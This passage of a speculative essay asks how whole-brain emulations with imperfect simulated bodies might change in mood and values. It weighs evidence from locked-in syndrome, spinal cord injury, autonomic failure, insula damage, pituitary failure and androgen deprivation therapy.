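An emulation could be used to test these theories in a way that no patient can. Suppose an emulated woman had lived for ten subjective years with constant cortisol and an unchanging heartbeat, had become noticeably colder, and then received a correct body. If McKenzie is right, her personality should soon return to normal, like that of a thyroid patient on the right dose. If interoceptive inference is right, she should first find her new heartbeat disturbing, then recover as her brain learned to expect it. If Damasio is right, her old markers should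 work again, but she would have few reliable ones for anything she had met since the scan, including the friends she had made during those ten years. Her owners could also start a second copy from the original scan in the corrected body. If the two women still disagreed about what mattered after several months, the years in the faulty body would have changed her values as well as her mood.

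## Surveys of people with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and can think, but they can hardly move. *Locked-in syndrome: a challenge for embodied cognitive science* argues that anyone who claims the body is crucial to thinking must explain exactly what they mean, since these patients still think largely as before.

The usual cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the front of the pons, part of the brainstem. According to Pistoia, Carolei and colleagues (2017), in *Embodied Medicine*, the damage interrupts the pathways from the cortex to the spinal cord, to the motor nerves of the brainstem and to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. In the classic form, a patient can't speak or move her limbs, but she can blink and move her eyes up and down, and uses these movements as a code to communicate. In the incomplete form, she can also move something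 else, perhaps a finger or her head. In the total or complete form, she can't move even her eyes.

Patients with locked-in syndrome can usually see and hear, and they keep bodily sensation to varying degrees, according to *From armchair to wheelchair* (Nizzi, Demertzi and colleagues, 2012). In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain that affected their sleep, thinking and quality of life. The hypothalamus and the glands lie outside the damaged area, so hormones still circulate, and patients still sleep and wake.

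Locked-in syndrome is therefore a much better model of losing the ability to act than of losing a body. Nizzi and colleagues similarly write that it affects the sense of agency rather than the sense of embodiment. A contented patient with normal cortisol and a normal heartbeat tells us little about an emulation that has neither. Such a patient is more like an emulation whose body simulator works but which has not yet adapted to its generic spinal cord.

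### Well-being and the unhappy minority

Most of the evidence on how patients feel about their lives comes from surveys of members of one organisation, the French Association of Locked-in Syndrome. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno et al., 2011) measured well-being once, and *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau et al., 2015) measured it twice, six years apart. Nizzi and colleagues asked patients whether they still felt like the same person.

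| Survey | Questionnaires sent | Returned | Patients behind the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues | 168 | 91 (54%) | 65 |
| Rousseau and colleagues | 197 in 2007 | 67 (34%), of whom 39 replied again in 2013 | 30 with scores from both years |
| Nizzi and colleagues | 168 | 53 (32%) | 44 |

The first two teams sent out their questionnaires within about a year of each other, so many of the same people probably answered both. The two surveys shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

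Both well-being surveys used the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment, a single rating from −5 to +5, where +5 is the best period of the patient's life before the injury and −5 is the worst period they have ever had. Using their own lives as the reference makes patients less likely to rate themselves against other disabled people, but it also makes the score depend on how they now remember the past. People with paraplegia may remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs.

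In the first survey, 47 of the 65 patients (72%) rated their lives at 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4, close to the worst time they could remember. Bruno and colleagues counted a rating of 0 as happy, which is generous, but the median of +3 suggests that the happy majority doesn't depend on the cut-off. Most patients counted as happy even though half the sample reported severe restrictions on taking part in normal life and only 21% spent most of the day on activities they thought important.

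Unhappy patients were more likely to be anxious, to have been injured more recently and to have recovered no speech. They were also less satisfied with their leisure and with their ability to get about and cope with events. Income, religion and living with a partner made no clear difference. Together, all the factors explained only 38% of the variation in ratings. The researchers suggest that personality might account for some of the rest, but they didn't measure it.

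Only about half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, so a patient could apparently rate her life at +3 and still not want anyone to prolong it. Among the unhappy patients, only 14% wanted to be resuscitated. But just four of the 59 patients who answered the question about euthanasia wished for it.

Among the 30 patients with two scores, quality of life improved over the six years for 11, stayed the same for 10 and worsened for 9. Rousseau and colleagues describe this as stable because 21 patients' scores had not fallen. Random variation would produce roughly the same split, but there was no sign of a general decline. Patients whose physical condition had worsened did not rate their lives significantly lower than the others, although there were only 11 of them, so the survey could have missed a fair-sized difference.

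Patients who relied on a yes-no code rated their lives lower than those who didn't (a median of 2 against 3), though the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. This result and the first survey's finding about speech suggest that being able to start a conversation matters more to well-being than being able to move an arm. That would help emulation, since text output is much easier to build than a convincing body.

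### Adaptation and changed priorities

Nobody measured these patients' happiness before their injuries. A good rating eight years later could mean that paralysis hardly affected their mood, or that their mood fell sharply and then recovered. Patients injured longer ago tended to be happier, which suggests recovery. But Bruno and colleagues note that the same pattern would appear if unhappy patients died sooner.

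The six-year follow-up can't settle this. Rousseau and colleagues recorded only two deaths, so deaths during the study can't explain much. But their typical patient had already been locked in for about seven years when the study began, and they cite a death rate of 87% in the first four months after a stroke. The survivors had probably done most of their adapting long before the first questionnaire. Bruno and colleagues think well-being may take up to a year to stabilize, and they recommend a moratorium on requests to die until then.

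Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may be those who managed to reorder their needs and values, while the unhappy ones couldn't give up those of their previous life. Rousseau and colleagues describe three changes that could occur while a patient's score stays steady. She may redefine what a good life is, weight its parts differently, or shift the internal standard by which she picks a number. The first two change what she cares about, but the third changes only how she uses the scale. A single rating can't distinguish the third from the other two.

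If that explanation is right, the most reassuring finding about mood is also evidence that people's values change when their bodies fail. The change need not be worrying. If a man stops caring about football and starts caring more about talking to his daughter, his friends probably wouldn't say he had become a worse person. It would be more worrying if an emulation became less honest, but the surveys contain no evidence about changes of that kind. None of the three research teams gave patients a personality or values questionnaire, or asked relatives whether the patient's character had changed.

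The question about resuscitation is again the closest thing to a repeated measure of values. Of the 23 patients who wanted it in 2007, 15 still wanted it in 2013. Over the same period, one patient who had wished for euthanasia stopped wishing for it. People's views on these questions also change with age, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much of the change came from being locked in.

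### Who answers, and who helps

The people who replied were probably better off than those who didn't. In the first survey, the patients who left the well-being questions blank had more pain and less education than those who answered. The respondents were also less locked in than the name of the condition implies, since 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs. People who join a patients' association may also have more support than people who don't. The syndrome is so rare that researchers can't easily find participants elsewhere. For *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*, Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues (2019) searched a national register covering eight years and found ten patients, four of whom took part in the interviews and questionnaires.

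Most patients need someone to read out the questions and record the answers. A woman who depends on her husband for everything may not want to tell him that she is miserable, which would make the ratings too high. But Rousseau and colleagues don't know how many of their forms a carer filled in on the patient's behalf, and that could make the ratings too low. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, reports that carers and relatives tend to assume a worse quality of life than patients describe.

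I still expect the true share of unhappy patients to be higher than 28%, because so many patients are missing and the known differences mostly suggest that the missing patients are less happy.

### Feeling like the same person

Nizzi and colleagues gave patients fifteen statements, five each on identity, the body and meaning in life, such as "I still am the same person" and "This body is not mine anymore, it is not me". With a carer present, patients blinked once for total agreement and up to four times for total disagreement. Disagreeing took more effort, but half the statements were worded negatively, so a tired patient who agreed with everything would have scored near the middle. For comparison, 20 healthy hospital staff answered as they imagined they would if they were locked in.

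Each answer scored between −2 and +2, so totals could run from −30 to +30. A positive score meant that the person felt continuous with her earlier self. The patients averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 7, and the staff averaged −1. More patients than staff had a positive profile, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The groups differed most clearly on meaning in life, which the staff expected to lose but the patients largely had not lost.

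The average score of 3 out of a possible 30 suggests that patients felt only weakly that they were still the same person. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the patients would have scored below zero, which the researchers interpreted as a break in identity. Patients who accepted their changed bodies tended to feel more like their old selves (a correlation of 0.31), as did those who found their lives meaningful (0.29). These correlations are modest and can't show whether accepting the body protects a person's sense of self or a stable sense of self helps a person accept the body.

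Nizzi and colleagues distinguish feeling like the same person from being the same person, and the two could differ widely for an emulation. An emulated woman who had gradually become colder might sincerely agree that she was the same person, while her husband disagreed. The survey quantifies the kind of testimony that McKenzie relies on, but it doesn't include the outside evidence he would prefer.

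### Recognising other people's emotions

Pistoia, Conson and colleagues (2010), in the experiment *Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome*, tested patients who had completely lost voluntary movement of the face. The patients tried to recognise other people's facial expressions and rated their own emotional responses to affecting scenes. They were selectively worse at recognising negative expressions. The researchers think this is because people understand a facial expression partly by imitating it, so someone who can't frown has lost one way of knowing what a frown means.

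The brain damage itself could also explain the result. The stroke cuts both the connection between the cortex and the cerebellum and the outgoing path to the face, so the patients may have lost some of the brain's processing as well as the ability to move their faces. The experiment can't separate these effects. In an emulation, the connections would be intact, and engineers could switch a simulated face on and off to see whether recognition changed.

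If the imitation account is right, this is the most plausible way in any of the locked-in research that paralysis could change how someone behaves. A person who often fails to notice that someone is frightened or upset will treat them worse, even if her principles haven't changed.

### When even the eyes stop moving

Most research on complete locked-in syndrome concerns people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Some patients have learned to communicate through a brain-computer interface, which translates brain activity into letters or answers. For years, however, nobody managed to establish such communication with patients who had already lost all movement. In 2008 the psychologists Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer suggested that these attempts failed because goal-directed thinking might fade away in complete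 paralysis.

The idea that complete paralysis could stop a person from forming intentions comes from research on learning. An animal that presses a lever for food will eventually stop pressing if the food stops coming. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024) traces the reasoning to the old theory that ideas grow out of actions and their effects. On this account, a person acts, notices the result, compares it with what she wanted and adjusts the next attempt. If nothing she intends ever has a result, she may stop intending anything. This would be the most serious harm paralysis could do to an emulation, since a mind that no longer wanted anything would hardly have values.

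But ALS affects more than movement. In *The Elusive Goal of BCI-based Communication with CLIS-ALS Patients*, Grosse-Wentrup argues that the disease brings a broad range of changes in the brain and cognition, which might explain why brain-computer interfaces failed with these patients. *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked in state* (2011) describes one patient who could no longer use sight or touch to communicate, but whose brain's electrical responses indicated that cognition remained. An earlier single-case study, *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, found that a patient at a late stage of the disease still learned to group stimuli as healthy people do, though perhaps more slowly.

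*Probing consciousness in a sensory-disconnected paralyzed patient* describes a stroke patient who came even closer to being a brain without a body. He had the total form of the syndrome and had also lost sight, hearing and touch. An analysis of his brain's resting electrical activity indicated that he was conscious, and his later progress confirmed it. So awareness can survive an extreme loss of both input and output. The case provides no information about his temperament, and his blood still carried its usual hormones.

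A 2017 paper that appeared to refute the fading-thought hypothesis was later retracted by its journal. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) claimed that four completely locked-in patients answered yes-no questions correctly about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Birbaumer, the senior researcher, told PsyPost (2017) that the results overturned his own theory. Because of the retraction, neither the accuracy figure nor the patients' apparent answers can count as evidence. Birbaumer has not abandoned the wider idea, and in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (2024) he still explains the successes and failures of brain–computer interfaces partly through a motor theory of thinking and emotion.

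Better evidence comes from a man with ALS, born in 1985, described in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). Surgeons placed two small grids of 64 electrodes each in the movement areas of his cortex. When someone else moved his fingers, neurons near the electrodes responded, so signals from his body were still arriving. But asking him to imagine moving produced no usable signals, and after 86 days the researchers instead converted the firing rate of a few neurons into the pitch of a tone. He learned to raise the pitch for yes and lower it for no, which let him choose among groups of letters read out by a synthetic voice.

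He began spelling on day 106. He spelled intelligible messages on 44 of the 107 days when he tried, at about one character a minute. Many were about his care, such as the position of his head. He also asked for goulash soup, a beer and an album by the band Tool, played loud. He suggested improvements to the speller and invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. On day 462 he wrote that his greatest wish was a new bed and to come along to a barbecue the next day.

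Some caution is necessary because Chaudhary and Birbaumer were also first and last author on the retracted paper, and three members of their own team judged which messages were intelligible. But whole sentences are much harder to produce by accident than 70% correct answers to yes-no questions, and in the first sessions he correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's. It is less certain that he was completely locked in. His eye movements still differed slightly between yes and no when the researchers averaged over tens of attempts, although nobody could use them to communicate.

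His messages are hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting things depends on being able to move, but they are a weaker test of long-term effects. He had used an eye-movement system until February 2019 and received the implant that March, so he had gone only four or five months without reliable communication when he started to spell. After that, his intentions had results again, so the hypothesis would also predict that his goals would last. Silvoni and colleagues, including Birbaumer, now stress the length of complete immobility and the patient's social surroundings as factors that might determine whether thinking fades.

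An emulation running a thousand times faster than real time could pass his four or five months in a few hours. It would go through more than five subjective years while its engineers spent a weekend repairing a broken output. If the hypothesis is even partly true, the engineers should give it some way to get a response before starting it, or pause it until they can. A slow channel might be enough, since the man with the implant got by on one letter a minute.

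## Patients who lost bodily sensation or a hormone

Locked-in patients still receive most of their bodies' signals. This section covers patients who have lost some of those signals. Most of these patients can speak, so they can describe what changed, and researchers can give them the same tasks as healthy people.

Each condition removes some signals and leaves others. In the table, arousal means the body's preparation for action, including a faster heartbeat, sweating and higher blood pressure. The sympathetic nerves, which leave the spinal cord between the chest and the waist, produce most of this arousal.

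| Condition | Lost | Still present | Nearest fault in an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal cord injury in the neck | Sensation from the trunk and legs, and the brain's control of arousal | The face, the vagus nerve and most hormones | Absent signals |
| Pure autonomic failure | The arousal responses themselves | Sensation from a body that hardly reacts | Signals stuck at a constant value |
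| Insula damage | A brain region that receives inner-body signals | The signals, which also reach other regions | An error in the brain model |
| Pituitary failure with replacement hormones | The natural rise and fall of several hormones | Steady doses of some of them | Constant hormones, and others that nobody supplies |
| Androgen deprivation for prostate cancer | Nearly all testosterone | Most other hormones and all sensation | An absent hormone |

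### Emotion after spinal cord injury

A complete spinal cord injury blocks sensation from below the damaged point and commands from the brain to the body below it. An injury at the base of the spine leaves nearly all of the body connected to the brain, while one high in the neck leaves little more than the head connected. According to *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, injuries at or above the middle of the chest also disrupt the sympathetic nerves and cause low blood pressure with episodes of uncontrolled high pressure. If emotion depends on signals from the body, people with higher injuries should feel less emotion.

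Hohmann (1966) reported this pattern in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*. Hohmann, a paraplegic psychologist at a hospital for American veterans, interviewed 25 men he knew well, five with injuries at each of five levels of the spine. The interviews took place a median of 11 years after injury. Each man compared how he had felt during a notable emotional experience before his injury and a comparable one since.

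Sexual excitement was weaker in 24 of the men, anger in 20 and fear in 18. The largest losses were in men with high injuries. Seven of the ten men injured in the neck or upper chest said their fear had greatly decreased, but none of the ten with the lowest injuries did. One man with a neck injury had dropped a cigarette in bed where he couldn't easily reach it. He knew he could have burned to death, but he hadn't felt afraid. He described his anger as "thinking mad, not shaking mad".

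Not every emotion weakened. Tearfulness at films, church services and goodbyes increased in 23 of the 25 men. The increase didn't depend on the level of their injury, so Hohmann doubted that the loss of bodily signals explained it, and suggested mild depression or a greater awareness of tender feelings. Grief showed no clear trend, and 11 men couldn't compare it before and after their injury.

A few of the men described something closer to a change of character. One who used to get into fights said far fewer things upset him now. Another said he used to hit people without arguing first, but now had time to think. A third had been unfaithful to two previous wives and no longer wanted to be. Weaker bodily arousal might explain all these changes, but so might age, a better marriage or the risk of starting a fight from a wheelchair. One man said he was more cautious because he knew he couldn't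 take care of himself.

One man with a neck injury still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice. He said that people would take advantage of him if he didn't, but that the anger no longer had any heat in it. He seems to have kept his opinion of injustice and his way of responding to it after losing much of the feeling. Hohmann thought displays of anger like this were learned habits. An emulation with the same loss might look unchanged to its family for years.

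### Doubts about the weakened emotions

Some of these men had reported few changes when a researcher named McKelligott interviewed them for a 1959 thesis. They later told Hohmann that they had not wanted McKelligott to think them odd, and that Hohmann, as a fellow paraplegic, would understand. They may finally have been telling the truth. But Hohmann already expected to find weaker emotions when he planned the study, and patients who liked him may have noticed this and answered accordingly.

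Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, repeated the study with 37 patients in the Netherlands and tried to remove this bias. They taught their interviewers both sides of the debate and told them that both were equally valid. Each patient compared two events, which had to match in cause and in how much they had mattered to the patient. The patients then marked the statements on a list that applied to each event. Some statements described the body, such as "My hands were shaky", and others described thoughts and urges, such as wanting to be comforted.

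Only 23 patients could recall comparable frights from before and after their injury. Their average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. For anger, neither score changed significantly. Patients with higher injuries reported fewer bodily signs of fear than those with lower ones, but their mental fear was no weaker. On separate rating scales, patients mostly rated their emotions as unchanged or stronger, as did the 14 with neck injuries. Of the 34 who rated the intensity of their grief, 15 said that it had increased and none said that it had decreased.

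The steady bodily score is surprising in people who have lost most of their bodily sensation. Bermond and colleagues note that some patients felt emotion in parts of the body where they could no longer feel anything else, much as amputees feel a missing limb. Damaged spinal reflexes can also produce stronger sensations in the parts that still work. The phantom feelings fit both Damasio's "as if" loop and the predictive theories, because in each the brain can produce a bodily feeling it has learned to expect.

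Bermond and colleagues also suggest an explanation for Hohmann's earlier result. Hohmann asked patients for a "particularly notable" experience from before the injury but only for a comparable one from after it, so the first was probably stronger to begin with. At the end of their own study, Bermond and colleagues explained its purpose and mentioned that most theories give the body a role in emotion, and about 20% of the patients then changed their account of their own emotions. A sympathetic interviewer with a hypothesis could have influenced patients more than this short explanation did.

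They argue that the two sets of patients were not so different, because Hohmann's men also described less trembling along with a full mental emotion. This fits the man who got "thinking mad", but not his account of the cigarette, when he says he felt no fear at all. The Dutch study also has weaknesses. It relied on memories several years old, and life with a spinal injury may contain more frightening and upsetting events, which would hide a loss of feeling.

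### Comparisons with healthy people

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by showing patients and healthy people the same emotional pictures and comparing their responses. *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion* (Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues, 2002) did this with 19 patients and 19 healthy people of the same sex, age and education. Both groups rated the pictures as equally pleasant or unpleasant and equally arousing, and the patients reported no less emotion. The patients' hearts also responded normally, slowing more for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones. A sample this small has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so the study rules out a large loss of feeling but not a moderate one.

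*Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes* (Moro, Beccherle and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on thinking and emotion after spinal injury and found inconsistent results on emotional intensity. The review counts a 1988 study by Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher among those that found stronger emotions after injury. In that study, people who were more aware of their heartbeat reported more intense fear and sadness. The review wrongly lists Bermond and colleagues among the studies that found weaker emotions, so its count of results on each side isn't reliable.

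Patients do differ consistently from healthy people in their involuntary responses. In the picture study, healthy people sweated more at unpleasant pictures than at other ones, but patients did not. Moro and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people watched videos of someone in pain. Patients and healthy people judged the pain the same way, but the patients' facial muscles and sweat glands responded less. Guadagni, Sarà and Conson (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, similarly conclude that patients tend to work out what an emotional scene means instead of sharing the feeling. Patients who had been injured longer scored lower on some measures of empathy.

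The emotions most affected may be the ones that prepare a person to fight or run. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss an experiment by Pistoia's group in which people with complete spinal injuries had trouble judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes but recognised facial expressions normally. These people can still move their faces, unlike the locked-in patients who had trouble recognising negative expressions. The contrast supports the explanation that the locked-in patients had trouble because they could not imitate the expressions.

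The nearest thing to a personality test in this research is a questionnaire on emotional skills that 110 patients and 80 healthy people answered. Moro and colleagues report that the patients scored lower on stress tolerance, impulse control, flexibility and independence, and that people with higher injuries had larger deficits. The two groups did not differ in empathy, relationships with others or social responsibility. Some of the lower scores may reflect disability more than character, since a person who needs help getting dressed will naturally report less independence.

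Depression affects roughly a quarter of people with spinal injuries, which paralysis, pain and lost work could easily explain. There are also signs of a change in the brain. Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues scanned patients while they learned to associate an angry face with an electric shock to the arm. According to Moro and colleagues, the patients had more activity than healthy people in areas that process pain and less in a region that may be involved in low mood. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (2012), Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues compared 30 patients with 16 healthy people and found that the patients had more symptoms of depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself and one's body.

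Spinal injury also affects the brain's physical condition. Patients often have low blood pressure, poor temperature control and disturbed breathing at night, and Moro and colleagues link all three to worse attention or memory. In one experiment, warming improved attention and working memory in patients with neck injuries but not in healthy people. A patient may therefore be slow or irritable because her brain is cold or short of oxygen. An emulation would have neither problem unless someone programmed it in, so studying these patients could lead us to overestimate the harm from losing bodily signals.

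### Decisions without signals from the spinal cord

Damasio's theory predicts that people who can't feel their bodies will make riskier choices. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, tested this by giving the Iowa Gambling Task to patients with complete injuries at the sixth vertebra of the neck. Over 100 cards, the patients chose about as well as matched healthy people and ended with about as much money.

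North and O'Carroll suggest that bodily feedback through the vagus nerve, other nerves in the head and hormones may matter as much as feedback through the spinal cord, or more. They also cite a conference report by Damasio's group that people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, drew too many cards from the losing decks. Neuropathy can damage the vagus as well as the nerves of the limbs, so both results could be right.

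A recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, describes the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion as "rather overwhelming". This is nearly right for bodily signals that travel through the spinal cord, since a person can lose most of them and still feel strong emotions and make sensible decisions. But North and O'Carroll's patients still had a vagus nerve and a full set of hormones, and an emulation may have neither.

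### A body that no longer reacts

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that produce arousal degenerate. The brain and ordinary sensation stay largely intact, but the heart hardly speeds up under stress, and blood pressure falls when the patient stands. When something frightens the patient, the brain sends the usual commands and then senses a body that has not responded. Damasio's prefrontal patients had the reverse problem. An emulation whose programmers had fixed its heart rate at sixty beats a minute would be in much the same position as a patient with autonomic failure.

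*Bodily maps of emotions and pain* notes that people with pure autonomic failure still experience emotions. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of William James's theory. But their emotions could be weaker, so the finding doesn't show how much the loss matters.

The disease also has effects unrelated to feedback. Guaraldi, Poda and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Function in Peripheral Autonomic Disorders*, tested 12 patients with normal brain scans while they sat, lay down and were tilted upright, because changing posture changes their blood pressure. Thinking gets worse when the pressure falls sharply, according to *Potential Interactions between the Autonomic Nervous System and Higher Level Functions*. A patient who seems emotionally flat sitting up might be more alert lying down. The 12 patients were also 68 years old on average and adapting to a failure that had come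 late in life.

*Bodily maps of emotions and pain* is mainly about a different fault, a false signal that never stops. People with chronic pain coloured in the parts of the body where they felt each emotion. They chose the same regions as healthy people but felt the emotions there less strongly. They also reported much more anxiety, depression, fear and anger. The researchers suggest that constant pain may interfere with signals from the inner organs, though the misery of pain could cause the bad moods by itself. Either way, the result shows that a person can feel emotions less in the body and still be more emotional overall.

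### Damage to the insula

*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who had lost much of both insulas and of two other regions important to emotion, and who was still emotionally aware of pain. If feelings depended on the insula, people who had lost it on both sides should feel very little. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein, Damasio and colleagues, 2012) reports that self-awareness can survive similar damage. The two papers share several authors and may describe the same person, so they shouldn't count as independent cases.

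Insula damage does seem to affect how people treat others. Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015), in *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, found that it made patients less sensitive to other people's emotions. *The perspectives of mapping and monitoring of the sense of self*, a paper on brain surgery, links insula damage with changes in personality, mood, empathy and resistance to stress, which sometimes lead to divorce or a change of career. These are the clearest changes of character in any patients in this section, but they follow brain damage, whereas an emulation with a poor body simulator would have a working insula that received bad signals. The surgical cases would be a better guide to an emulation whose insula had been copied badly in the scan.

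In 2007, Naqvi and colleagues reported that some smokers with insula damage had quit easily and immediately, without relapsing or feeling any urge to smoke afterward. According to the review *The Insula*, this happened more often after damage to the insula than after damage elsewhere in the brain.

Later studies followed patients over time. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* reports that, among 156 smokers hospitalized with a stroke, those with insula damage were more likely to go three months without smoking and had fewer cravings and withdrawal symptoms. When researchers inactivated the insula in rats, the rats sought less nicotine but ate as before. Insula damage may therefore weaken one desire without affecting another.

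The insula may not be the only region involved. Jing, Jing and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in smokers with damage to the dorsal striatum, a deeper region involved in habits (*Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage*). They studied only 11 such patients and 20 for comparison. If damage to a habit region also ends smoking, the loss of a bodily craving can't be the whole explanation.

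Losing the craving for cigarettes was in some ways a benefit to the smokers, since most smokers say they want to quit. An emulation that lost some of its bodily urges might likewise find it easier to live by its stated values. But people also rely on urges to do what they value, as when discomfort at a friend's distress makes them call the friend. An engineer who removed urges would have to know which ones the person would be glad to lose.

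### Replacement hormones after pituitary failure

The pituitary gland releases hormones that control other glands, along with vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. When the gland fails, patients take replacement hormones, usually in fixed doses. They get roughly the right amount of each hormone, but their brains no longer control its release from moment to moment. This is the closest human case to a body simulator that holds each hormone at a constant value.

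People who lack vasopressin pass large amounts of urine and are constantly thirsty. The drug desmopressin controls these symptoms well. Yet patients who take enough of it often still have anxiety, low mood, poor sleep and a weak sex drive, according to *Plasma oxytocin levels in response to glucagon*. *Oxytocin substitution therapy in patients with AVP deficiency (central diabetes insipidus)* notes that patients have the same psychological problems whether or not they have also lost other pituitary hormones, so the loss of those hormones can't fully explain the problems.

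A lack of oxytocin may be one cause. The hypothalamus makes oxytocin in the same small clusters of cells as vasopressin, so damage that stops one may stop the other. Besides its role in childbirth and breastfeeding, oxytocin affects attachment, fear and the recognition of emotions. Doctors do not normally replace missing oxytocin.

A single blood test is a poor way to detect oxytocin deficiency because the body releases the hormone in pulses and breaks it down quickly. *Arginine Vasopressin Deficiency and Oxytocin Deficiency in the Endocrine Clinic* reports that studies have variously found patients' resting levels to be lower than normal, higher than normal and no different. In 2023, Atila and colleagues therefore tried to provoke oxytocin release by giving patients and healthy people 100 milligrams of MDMA (ecstasy), which normally causes a surge of the hormone.

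The review *Oxytocin* reports that the two groups had the same level of oxytocin in their blood before taking MDMA. Afterwards, the level rose eightfold in the healthy people but did not rise in the patients, who felt little or none of the usual pleasure. Both groups became more anxious at first, but only the healthy people's anxiety fell when their oxytocin peaked. MDMA acts on several other chemicals in the brain, so the experiment can't prove that the missing oxytocin caused the missing pleasure, though the timing suggests that it contributed.

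A body simulator could fail in the same way. Its programmers might check every hormone in an emulated woman at rest, find them all normal and miss that one of them never rises. She might be pleasant company on an ordinary day but get none of the usual comfort from a reunion with her sister. To find the fault, someone would have to put her in situations that normally change the hormone and compare her response with a healthy person's.

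Oxytocin deficiency may also affect how people respond to others. *Hypopituitarism is associated with lower oxytocin concentrations and reduced empathic ability* reports both problems in people with underactive pituitary glands. *Arginine Vasopressin Deficiency and Oxytocin Deficiency in the Endocrine Clinic* describes another study, in which male patients had more depression and anxiety than healthy men and more difficulty identifying their own feelings. These studies mostly measured mood and social perception, so they don't show whether replacing a hormone preserves a person's Big Five traits, which would be the most useful comparison for an emulation.

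The effects of losing the hormone are hard to separate from the effects of whatever caused the loss. Tumours, inflammation and head injuries cause many of these deficiencies, and they or the surgery to treat them can damage the hypothalamus and nearby parts of the brain. A patient may also be anxious because she has had a brain tumour. *Oxytocin substitution therapy in patients with AVP deficiency (central diabetes insipidus)* describes a randomised trial that compares oxytocin with a placebo in these patients. If oxytocin relieves their symptoms, the missing hormone is probably part of the cause. If it doesn't, brain damage becomes a more likely explanation, although scheduled doses might also fail because they don't arrive when the brain would have released the hormone.

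### Depression after the loss of testosterone

Many prostate cancers need testosterone to grow, so doctors treat them with drugs that stop the body making it or block its effects. This treatment, androgen deprivation, removes a hormone from men who have had it since puberty and whose brains are usually healthy. These men also far outnumber the patients in any study of spinal injury or insula damage.

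A 2017 meta-analysis of 18 studies and 168,756 men found a 41% higher risk of depression in men who had androgen deprivation therapy, according to *The role of testosterone, the androgen receptor, and hypothalamic-pituitary–gonadal axis in depression*. If 10 in 100 men would have become depressed without the therapy, about 14 would with it. Most of the men did not become clinically depressed. *Androgen Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* reports that some men became tired, tense or irritable. Relatives of a man who stayed that way for years might say his personality had changed.

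The main alternative explanation is that men who need the treatment are sicker. The 2017 researchers still found the link when they looked only at men whose cancer had not spread, which counts against this explanation. *Prognostic factors for mental wellbeing in prostate cancer*, a review from 2023, found no connection between cancer stage and depression in five studies, but rated that evidence as very uncertain. It estimated from four pooled studies that the risk of depression was 65% higher with the treatment.

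Nowakowska, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Second-generation Antiandrogens With Depression Among Patients With Prostate Cancer*, followed 30,069 men aged 66 or over. Depression was about twice as common in those who took newer, more potent drugs as in those who had older hormone treatment or none. This fits an effect of dose, but the difference could also arise because doctors tend to give the newer drugs to men with more advanced cancer, and because patients take one of them, abiraterone, with a steroid that can itself affect mood.

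Some men have the treatment in cycles, with breaks that let their testosterone recover. The 2017 analysis found that they were no less likely to become depressed than men treated continuously, which is hard to explain by missing testosterone alone. Perhaps the repeated rise and fall harms mood as much as a constant lack, or perhaps the breaks are too short to help. If the first explanation is right, engineers who repeatedly switched an emulation's hormones on and off to test them could do as much harm as leaving them off.

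### Combined losses and longer lives

Adding up the results for separate conditions can't predict the effect of losing several channels at once, because the channels can partly replace one another. Someone deaf in one ear can still follow a conversation, so a study of such people would suggest that ears hardly matter. If North and O'Carroll are right that the vagus nerve and hormones made up for the lost spinal signals, an emulation lacking all three could do badly on a task that each group of patients could manage.

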